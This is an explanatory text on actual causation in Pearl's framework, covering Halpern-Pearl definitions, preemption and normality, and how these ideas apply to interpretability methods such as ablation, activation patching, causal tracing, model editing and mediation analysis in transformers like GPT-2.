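Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed an investigator to apply it in altered circumstances. She divides the variables into those on the route from the cause to the outcome and those off to the side. X = x is then an actual cause of Y = y if all of these are true:

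1. X = x and Y = y both occurred.
2. She can choose values for the side variables such that changing X would change Y.
3. As long as X keeps its actual value, Y does too, whichever of the side variables she sets to the chosen values and whichever of the route variables she resets to their actual values.

A further condition removes irrelevant parts from a cause, so "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

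To test whether the first fire is a cause, the investigator sets F₂ to 0. The house then burns only if the first fire occurs, which satisfies condition 2. With the first fire burning, the house burns whether F₂ is 0 or 1, which satisfies condition 3. The first fire is therefore a cause, and so is the second.

To test whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, the analyst sets B to 0. The bottle then shatters only if Suzy throws, and if she throws, it shatters under every change that condition 3 allows, so her throw is a cause.

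Billy's throw can make a difference only if Suzy's stone does not hit, so the investigator sets S to 0. The bottle then shatters only if Billy throws. But Billy's stone did not actually hit the bottle, so under condition 3 she can reset B_hit to 0. With S also at 0, the bottle stays intact even though Billy threw. Setting S_hit to 0 instead fails for the same reason, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

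In Halpern and Pearl's weaker 2001 version of condition 3, the investigator always changed all the side variables together. Suppose Ann loads a gun for Ben, who does not fire it, and Carl shoots the prisoner dead. If Ben had fired and Carl had not, the prisoner would have died only if Ann had loaded the gun, so the 2001 definition counts her action as a cause of death. The 2005 version also requires the investigator to consider stopping Carl without making Ben fire. In that case the prisoner survives even though Ann loaded the gun, so her action is not a cause.

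### Halpern's revision

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) simplified the test by letting the investigator hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Condition 3 then holds automatically, because setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, the investigator holds B_hit at its actual value, 0. With B_hit held there, no stone would have hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. People would argue in much the same way, by pointing out that Billy's stone never touched the bottle. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever variables the investigator holds at their actual values.

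In the fire example, by contrast, the second fire did occur, so the investigator can hold F₂ only at 1, and removing the first fire then does not change the outcome. The house survives only if she removes both fires. Halpern therefore counts the two fires together as the cause, and each fire as part of a cause.

| | But-for test | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fire | not a cause | a cause | part of a cause |
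| Suzy's throw | not a cause | a cause | a cause |
| Billy's throw | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |

If both fires had been needed to burn the house, each would pass the but-for test and be a cause under all three definitions. Unlike the 2005 definition, the 2015 definition thus distinguishes fires that were each enough from fires that were both needed.

The definitions also disagree about a polluted river. One company dumps 100 kilograms of waste, another dumps 60, and the fish die. Halpern considers three possible lethal amounts:

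| Amount that kills the fish | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | each company is a cause | each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | the larger polluter is a cause; the smaller may be | only the larger polluter is a cause |
| 50 kg | each company is a cause | the two together are the cause |

With a threshold of 80 kilograms, whether the smaller polluter is a cause under the 2005 definition depends on how much the larger one could have dumped. If the model allows the larger polluter to dump 50 kilograms, the smaller one is a cause, because its 60 kilograms would then have made the difference. If the model allows the larger polluter to dump only 0 or 100 kilograms, the smaller one is not a cause. Halpern notes that, legally, one would typically want to hold the smaller polluter partly responsible, but doubts that this should depend on the amounts the larger one could have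 dumped.

Under the 2005 definition, a vote for a losing candidate can count as a cause of the winner's victory. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. B's two voters don't count as causes of A's victory if only A and B are on the ballot, but they do if the ballot also lists candidate C, who gets no votes. The investigator can then imagine that eight of A's supporters chose C, which leaves A with 9 votes, B with 2 and C with 8. If one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied, so that person's vote for B counts as a cause of A's victory. The 2015 definition avoids this result because it does not let the investigator move the eight votes.

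### The choice of variables

The model can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's only if it has variables for the hits. With variables only for the throws and the shattering, the equation is Shatter = max(S, B), the same as for the fires, and the two throws have the same status. Halpern and Pearl call this dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug". They argue that anyone who blames Suzy rather than Billy should be able to point to something that would have been different if Billy had been responsible. For example, a lawyer trying to prove whose bullet killed a man might show which side it entered from.

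This is a good answer for the stones, since a camera could have recorded which one hit. It is less convincing for an example in Halpern's 2015 paper, which we can adapt to the house. We add a variable L, which is 1 if the second fire occurs without the first, and replace the last equation with H = max(F₁, L). The house burns in the same circumstances as before. But L is actually 0, and if the investigator holds it at 0, removing the first fire saves the house. The first fire is now the only cause, and the second is not even part of a cause. Halpern replies that someone who adds only this variable cares only whether the first fire was responsible. Swapping the two fires in the model would make the second the only cause, so each arsonist's lawyer could present a model in which only the other arsonist's fire is a cause.

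A better reply is that Pearl's framework requires that we can set each variable separately. If L just means "the second fire without the first", nobody could hold L at 0 while the second fire burned alone, so L does not belong in the diagram. The variables for the stones meet this requirement, since someone could catch Billy's stone before it hit.

Adding a legitimate variable can also change the verdict. When Billy blocks Suzy's stone, a model with variables for the throw, the block and the window implies, under both definitions, that her throw did not keep the window intact. If the model also has a variable for whether her stone is in the air, the investigator can keep the stone in the air, as it actually was, and suppose that Suzy never threw it. Billy would then have had no reason to block it, so the stone would have broken the window. In this larger model, her throw is therefore a cause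 of the window staying intact.

### Identical equations and what is normal

Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. The man's bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote, and the man survives. If N is 1 when there is no poison and D is 1 when there is an antidote, then survival equals max(N, D), and both N and D are 1. The equations for the burning house have the same form, and the variables have the same values. Yet most people would say that each fire helped to burn the house and that the antidote did nothing. Any definition of causation that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat the two cases alike.

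The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) sets out a similar argument by the philosopher Ned Hall, which compares a case of preemption with one where a threat triggers its own prevention. The two versions of Billy's behaviour illustrate it:

| Billy waits in case Suzy doesn't throw | Billy blocks Suzy's stone |
|---|---|
| Suzy throws: S = 1 | Suzy throws: S = 1 |
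| Her stone is in the air: A = S | Billy blocks: K = S |
| Billy throws: B = 1 − S | No stone is in the air: N = 1 − S |
| The window breaks: max(A, B) | The window stays intact: max(K, N) |

The two cases differ only in their labels. People readily agree that Suzy's throw broke the window in the first case, but they don't readily agree that it kept the window intact in the second.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations, and proposed adding information about what is normal. An investigator may then consider only circumstances that are at least as normal as what actually happened. She cannot call the antidote a cause, because she would have to imagine that someone had poisoned the coffee, or Suzy's blocked throw a cause, because she would have to imagine a stone in mid-air that nobody threw. For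 the house, she need only imagine that there was no fire, which is normal and therefore allowed.

This matches how people talk. If a professor and an administrator take the last pens, but only administrators are allowed to take them, it sounds more natural to say that the professor caused the shortage than that the administrator did. Halpern and Hitchcock also cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected their judgements about causes.

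But "normal" can mean moral, conventional, typical or statistically common, as Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge, and these senses can conflict. If poisoning were routine in the victim's household, the antidote might qualify as a cause of his survival, even though there was still no poison for it to neutralise. Two investigators could also agree on every event and equation but disagree about the cause. That may be acceptable in a theory of blame, but it is awkward for a scientist who wants to know how something works.

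Hitchcock concludes that no definition so far, including Pearl's, captures all our judgements. He suggests that "actual cause" may be a specialised and partly subjective concept that people apply on top of an objective causal structure. This seems right, because in every example above, people who disagree about the cause can still agree on what each intervention would have done.

### Removal and participation

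A researcher can therefore report the results of interventions without settling what "cause" means, but she has to be careful about what she infers from them. These are the results for the stones:

| Intervention | Bottle |
|---|---|
| Remove Suzy's throw | shatters |
| Remove Billy's throw | shatters |
| Remove both throws | stays intact |
| Remove Suzy's throw and hold Billy's stone to its actual miss | stays intact |
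| Remove Billy's throw and hold Suzy's stone to its actual hit | shatters |

If either throw alone is removed, the bottle still breaks, even though Suzy's stone broke it and Billy's touched nothing. An event can therefore play a part in an outcome even when removing it has no effect. Removing both throws shows that the bottle needed at least one of them to break, but not which stone broke it. The same problem arises in language models, where backup components can take over from one that researchers remove (see "Measuring the effect that passes through one component").

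Suzy's contribution shows up if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone missed. Her throw affects the bottle along two paths. It sends a stone at the bottle, and it prevents Billy's stone from hitting it. These effects cancel out in the ordinary but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, for the case in which Billy waits, that holding the backup at its actual value isolates the effect along the direct path.

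An effect found this way does not show that the throw was necessary. Suzy's stone helped produce the outcome, but the probability of necessity (PN) of her throw is zero, because stopping only Suzy would not have saved the bottle.

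## A neural network as a causal diagram

Researchers can hold one part of a neural network to its actual value and rerun the rest, exactly and as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun Suzy's throw with Billy's stone held to its actual miss. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Training sets the numbers in the calculation called weights. A researcher can then record any intermediate value, overwrite it and let the rest of the calculation continue.

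### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately.

Neither kind of component replaces a token's list. Each adds its own output to it, so every token has a running sum:

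h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here h_l is the sum after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention heads add, and m_l is what its feed-forward block adds. The model predicts the next word from the final sum at the last token.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat this calculation as a causal graph in Pearl's sense. The components are the variables, the network's own formulas are the structural equations, and the input is the outside cause. There are no feedback loops, because each layer uses only the results of earlier steps. There are no disturbances either, because the same input always produces the same values. (A chatbot's answers vary because software picks words at random from the probabilities the network has calculated.)

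Every component works from the sum of what came before, so almost every component has an arrow to almost every later one. The oat farm's diagram got its content from its missing arrows, but this diagram has few. When researchers propose a circuit, a set of components that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour, they add such content by claiming, in effect, that the behaviour would be much the same without the other arrows.

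### What becomes easier

The hardest problems in the earlier sections do not arise in a neural network. The researcher knows the arrows because she has the formulas. She can record every value, so no common cause inside the network need go unmeasured. She can set any component, and the premise Freedman doubted, that an intervention changes only one mechanism, holds by construction. She can also run the same input with and without the change, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

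The researcher has to decide what counts as a variable, which could be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or some combination of neurons. She must also choose a replacement value, a set of inputs and a measure of the output, such as the probability of the right word or whether that word remains the model's top prediction. Each of these choices can change the result.

### Why correlation still misleads

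Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, invented a network small enough to work through by hand. It has an input x, three hidden units and an output y:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output y always equals the input x. Across different inputs, h₁ and h₃ are both perfectly correlated with y, but only h₃ affects it. h₁ is correlated with y because x is a common cause of both, through the path h₁ ← x → h₃ → y.

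Adjusting for the input would not help, because h₁ has only one value for any given input, which leaves nothing to compare. The hospital would have had the same problem if its doctors had treated no mild cases. A researcher has to intervene on h₁ or read the formula for y to find out that h₁ has no effect on y.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about language models that refuse harmful requests. Values in one layer may predict refusal accurately only because something in an earlier layer influences both those values and the refusal. A large model's formulas are available but far too long for researchers to check this by reading them, so they rely on interventions.

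### Ways to replace a component

Let x be the input of interest, x′ another input, M a component, and M(x) its value on input x. The middle column of this table gives what goes to the right of the bar in P(y | …).

| Test | Interventions | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | do(x), do(M = 0) | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | do(x), do(M = average of M over many inputs) | What happens if its contribution no longer depends on the input? |
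| Resampling ablation | do(x), do(M = M(x′)), with x′ drawn at random | What happens if it carries information from an unrelated input? |
| Patching from x′ into x | do(x), do(M = M(x′)) | Does the output on x depend on this component's having its usual value? |
| Patching from x into x′ | do(x′), do(M = M(x)) | Can this component's value bring back the output that x produces? |
| Keep-only test | do(x), do(every component outside the circuit = a replacement value) | Can the circuit produce the behaviour without the rest? |

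In activation patching, researchers usually choose a corrupted input x′ that differs from the clean input x in one respect that matters for the behaviour. Corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run can give different answers. If either of two components is enough for the behaviour, like the two fires, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both, corrupting one removes the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

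### How a model starts a protein

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied removal, keep-only and patching tests to ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. Cells start nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences, many of which were shuffled or random.

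For the removal tests, they zeroed each layer's attention and each feed-forward block in turn, but only at the hidden position. Removing layer 6's attention was the only change with a widespread effect, and it stopped the model from predicting methionine in 91 per cent of sequences. Of that layer's 20 heads, removing head 8 alone had this effect in about 65 per cent of sequences, and removing any other single head had little effect. In roughly a quarter of sequences, then, the other heads together preserved the prediction without head 8, unless zeroing a whole layer's attention itself disrupts the model.

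The results changed when the researchers zeroed components at every position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 1, 2 and 4 also became necessary. These blocks help build the values at a marker that precedes every sequence, and head 8 draws its information from that marker. The first tests had left the marker intact. Whether a feed-forward block was necessary therefore depended on whether "the block" meant its output at one position or at all of them.

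In the keep-only tests, the model never predicted methionine when the researchers zeroed everything except the attention in layers 1 and 6. When they kept that attention at the hidden position and the three feed-forward blocks at the marker, the model predicted methionine in 80.4 per cent of sequences.

A circuit that passes this test can still behave differently from the full model on other inputs. When Jedryszek and Crook hid an amino acid in the middle of a protein, the isolated circuit predicted methionine 41 per cent of the time, while the full model never did. They conclude that other components normally override the circuit there. Adding a string of alanines, another amino acid, after the first position could cause the same override at that position. As the string grew, the score for methionine stayed about the same, but the score for alanine rose and overtook it after nine or ten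 alanines.

They used patching to find out how the model distinguishes the first position from later ones. The clean run hid the first amino acid, and the corrupted run hid a later one in the same sequence. Copying the marker's values from the clean run into the corrupted run had almost no effect, but copying the output of layer 6's attention at the hidden position fully restored the methionine prediction. The marker supplies the same information in both runs, so the runs differ in how strongly head 8 draws on it.

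### States that no input produces

Replacing a component's output can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, warn that zeroing a component may cause artificial disruption. If a component's output is always close to 5, later layers may depend on that, and zeroing it would then damage behaviour unrelated to the component's usual function. Using the average output can cause the same problem, because a component that always outputs either −1 or 1 may have an average of 0, a value it never takes.

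Resampling and patching use values that the component does take, but perhaps never together with the other values present. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the values of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Unless every value of one neuron can occur with every value of the other, some patches will produce an unnatural state. The paper also reports tests of three common intervention methods on language models, all of which moved the networks' internal values away from their natural distribution.

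The causal effect is still well defined, because the formulas give an output for any state. But a researcher usually wants to know how the network works on ordinary inputs, and she can draw the wrong conclusion about this from an intervention even when the output is what she predicted.

In the three-unit network, h₁ + h₂ equals x on every input, so a researcher might suspect that this sum carries the input to the output. She runs the network on 3, where the hidden values are (3, 0, 3), and patches in the sum from a run on 5. To change the sum from 3 to 5 without changing the difference between h₁ and h₂, she has to set h₁ to 4 and h₂ to 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, just as if the input had been 5, which seems to confirm her hypothesis. But h₁ never affects the output and h₂ is always 0 on real inputs, so the patch changed the output through a route that the network does not otherwise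 use.

Makelov and colleagues concede that this verdict depends on the choice of variables. Someone who described the three units using suitable combinations of their values could treat h₁ + h₂ as the real carrier and h₃ as the illusion. Such a description is less plausible in a full-sized model, because its variables would have to mix values from separate components.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The right answer is Mary. An earlier study had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes very little to this task. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used an optimisation method to find a combination of the block's internal values that seemed to encode the order of the names.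 They then did the same for the running sum after layer 8, through which all earlier information at the last token has to pass. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Feed-forward block | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| The combination they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
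| The same, without the part that should have no effect | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the values | −8% | 123.6% |

The block has 3,072 internal values but adds only 768 numbers to the running sum, so a large part of any combination may have no effect on the output. If the combination carries the information in normal operation, removing that part should make no difference. It made little difference for the combination in the running sum, but removed most of the effect for the one in the block. Patching the whole block even slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a combination with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is evidence against the idea that such a search reveals what the block has learned.

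The size of the effect also depends on which output is measured. The patch that reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases.

Grant and colleagues describe a similar problem with a simpler method, which adds the average difference between two classes of input. In their example, inputs of class A activate either the first or the second of three units, and the third unit is never active. Adding the average difference to inputs of class B makes the network classify them as A, so the patch appears to work. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the change comes entirely from the third unit. In an extended version of the network, the same patch also makes the network assign some inputs to a third class when another signal is moderately strong, which a researcher would miss by testing only with weak signals.

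Unnatural states are not always misleading. Zeroing h₁ in the three-unit network gives a state that no input except 0 produces, but the output does not depend on h₁, so the test correctly shows that h₁ has no effect on it. Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on the claim the researcher wants to support.

Grant and colleagues also tried to keep interventions closer to natural states by training them to match the average of real states with the intended properties. On simulated data, a measure of the interventions' distance from natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and they still produced the intended output more than 99 per cent of the time. They also worked better on classes outside the training data. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not guarantee that an intervention has opened no hidden route. They recommend that researchers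 report how far their interventions depart from natural states and repeat the interventions in different contexts.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If an intervention shows where a network stores a fact, one might expect that to be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers corrupted the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", then restored parts of the network to their clean values one at a time. This procedure is known as causal tracing. (The noisy input is itself something that no text could produce.)

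Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running sum after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward blocks at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

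They then changed the weights of one such block so that the Space Needle's values led to "Paris" instead. Their method, called ROME, produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time in a test on 10,000 facts. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two results agreed fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this by only 0.1 percentage points. Edits worked well at nearly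 every layer they tried, including layers where the fact's tracing effect was small.

The running sum makes this less surprising. A block that adds nothing in favour of "Seattle" can still be edited to add enough in favour of "Paris" to outweigh what the other blocks contribute. Tracing tests whether restoring a component's usual value can bring back the old answer, whereas an edit needs only some new value that produces a different one. Hase and colleagues likewise conclude that the two methods answer different questions, and do not regard the tracing results as wrong.

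Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They showed that a ROME edit has about the same effect as an intervention on one combination of a block's internal values. When they removed the part of that combination that cannot itself affect the output, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by opening an unused route, as in the three-unit network, even if the block does not store the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was.

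More recent work suggests that tracing is a rough guide at best. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Some researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, selects the seven adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each model.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared tracing with editing in models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both methods pointed to the last token of the subject's name and to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers. Within that region, the layers where edits worked best overlapped with those found by tracing but did not match them exactly. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers to edit in each model by testing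 edits at different layers.

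## Measuring the effect that passes through one component

When researchers patch a component, the output can change a lot or a little depending on whether they put a corrupted value into a clean run or a clean value into a corrupted run. Yet they often report the change from one direction as that component's share of the effect. Pearl's work on direct and indirect effects helps explain why the two directions can give different results.

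### Two settings of the cause at once

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through a mediator. Let x mean that a patient takes the drug and x′ that he does not, and let M(x) and M(x′) be the aspirin he would take in each case. Pearl defines two effects on the patient's outcome Y:

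direct effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

indirect effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

For the direct effect, the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, he doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as he would have taken with the drug.

Each definition requires the drug to have two settings at once, which researchers cannot arrange in an ordinary trial. To give an untreated patient M(x), the amount of aspirin he would have taken with the drug, they would first have to treat him to find out what that amount is, and then he would no longer be untreated. If they randomised the aspirin as well as the drug, they would learn the drug's effect at each fixed dose of aspirin. To calculate the direct effect from those results, they would have to assume that, among otherwise similar patients, those who would choose a high dose respond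 no differently from the rest, but people prone to headaches might well respond differently.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds that a direct effect of this kind has empirical meaning only if someone can say how to produce it in practice. Sometimes this is possible, as in Pearl's example of a manufacturer who wants to remove the side effect and asks whether the drug would still work. A trial of a headache-free version would answer this, provided the new version was otherwise identical.

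In a neural network, a researcher can measure the indirect effect for a pair of inputs, x and x′, by running the network on x′ and replacing a component's value with M(x), the value it takes on x. She doesn't need to assume anything about which inputs resemble each other.

### Two indirect effects and an interaction

One of Pearl's patients takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug works for him only with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Then the indirect effect defined above is 0, because giving him aspirin without the drug would not help him. But if he is on the drug and stops taking aspirin, he no longer recovers, so by that measure the whole effect passes through the aspirin.

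Researchers use conflicting names for these two measures. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect and a "total" indirect effect in 1992, and Pearl later renamed the pure direct effect "natural". Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, note that "natural indirect effect" now means one thing in Pearl's paper and another in later work, including their own. We can avoid the ambiguity by using the older words:

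pure indirect effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

total indirect effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

In a network, let x be the clean input and x′ the corrupted one. Restoring a component's clean value in the corrupted run measures its pure indirect effect. Corrupting the component in the clean run measures its total indirect effect. Subtracting the pure effect from the total one leaves the interaction:

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′).

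The interaction is the amount by which the component's effect changes when the rest of the network switches from the corrupted input to the clean one. The difference between the two runs, Y(x) − Y(x′), equals the direct effect plus the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. For Pearl's patient, the direct and pure indirect effects are both 0 and the interaction is 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that researchers now usually measure importance by corrupting components in a clean run, so their scores include the interaction. The scores are not wrong, because which effect is "pure" depends on which input is the baseline. If a researcher starts from the clean input and asks what corruption does, the corrupting test measures the pure effect and the restoring test includes the interaction. Pearl's paper already contained an equivalent relationship, in which the total effect equals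 the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add evidence of how large the interaction can be in language models.

Toy circuits show how much the tests' results can differ. Each circuit has two attention heads, A and B, whose values are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is max(A, B) if either head is enough and min(A, B) if the behaviour needs both. The table also includes a circuit in which the heads' contributions add up.

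| Circuit | Loss from corrupting A (total indirect effect) | Gain from restoring A (pure indirect effect) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both heads are needed | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Output is (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour, the behaviour is overdetermined, and a researcher who only corrupts heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the behaviour needs both heads, a researcher who only restores them one at a time would make the same mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes how a search that tests heads in sequence can miss one of them when both are needed. Restoring A has no effect, so the search discards A but leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings back the behaviour, and the search reports only B. If the search had started with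 B, it would have reported only A.

### Gender stereotypes in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made what they called a first attempt to interpret language models this way. After the words "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through a neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is a pure indirect effect, with "nurse" as the baseline.

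Vig and colleagues found that most of the effect passed through a few components. In GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, changing ten heads had as much effect on one set of sentences as changing all 144. By contrast, the separate indirect effects of neurons in the same model added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. The researchers concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects.

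Some of that gap may come from the choice of scale. Suppose each of two neurons multiplies the ratio of "he" to "she" by 10. Vig and colleagues measured the proportional increase, which is 9 for either neuron alone and 99 for both, so the neurons seem to interact strongly. On a logarithmic scale, their effects add up. An interaction therefore depends on both the network and how the researcher measures its output.

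### How GPT-2 Small predicts a name

The best-studied example of interacting components is the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for the name-prediction task in the previous section, in which it must supply "Mary" after words like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one before it converted the scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

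A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together do roughly this.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | carry information about each word to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | detect that John has already appeared, and signal where |
| Induction | 4 | produce a similar signal by another route |
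| S-Inhibition | 4 | steer the Name Movers away from John |
| Name Movers | 3 | copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output |
| Negative Name Movers | 2 | push the output away from Mary |
| Backup Name Movers | 8 | copy names when the Name Movers are missing |

They worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They replaced what one head sends directly to the output and held every other head at its usual value, much as we held Billy's stone to its actual miss. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names, which have no right answer because no name is repeated. This test identified the three Name Movers. They then repeated it one step further back to find which heads influence the Name Movers, and so on.

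Wang and colleagues then removed all three Name Movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. They expected to find any copies they had missed. The score difference fell by only 5 per cent. When they repeated the path patching with the Name Movers gone, other heads pushed the output towards Mary, and they called the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. Only four of these closely resembled the Name Movers. The two Negative Name Movers also had a weaker negative effect, and one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), began to push the output towards the right name.

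The researchers suspected, but did not test, that the model had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them.

On its own, the 26-head circuit kept 87 per cent of the score difference. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, but it no longer matched the model when the researchers removed the same heads from both. The 26-head circuit did better on that test. However, the researchers searched and found sets of heads whose removal had effects on the circuit and the model that differed by as much as 3.09 points, so the circuit is incomplete.

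The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4 per cent of the time. As they acknowledge, someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

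### Interactions in the name circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both indirect effects for every head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had a normal sentence and a corrupted one with three new names. These are some of the averages, in points of score difference:

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
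| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H10 | S-Inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run has the largest effect of any head, but corrupting it in the clean run has only the twelfth-largest, because the interaction cancels nearly nine tenths of its pure effect. Restoring L9H6 helps the model choose Mary, but so does corrupting it, so a researcher who ran only the corrupting test would conclude that this Name Mover harms performance.

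L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. It helps signal which name is repeated, and corrupting it in the clean run does more damage than corrupting any other head except one, but restoring it in the corrupted run has almost no effect. The corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so steering the Name Movers away from the repeated name doesn't help them find Mary. Restoring L5H5 helps only when the rest of the circuit is working, just as restoring one head in the toy circuit that needs both helps only when the other is working.

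The pure indirect effect also varied a lot between sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average.

The two tests often rank heads differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the tests put all the heads in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Task and model | How the corrupted input differs | Rank correlation |
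|---|---|---|
| Matching verb to subject, GPT-2 Small | one word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Predicting the name, GPT-2 Small | the two names change places | 0.919 |
| Predicting the name, GPT-2 Small | three new names | 0.509 |
| Predicting the name, GPT-2 Medium | three new names | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 XL | the starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows are for the same model and task and differ only in the corrupted sentences. A ranking of heads therefore depends as much on which inputs are compared as on the model.

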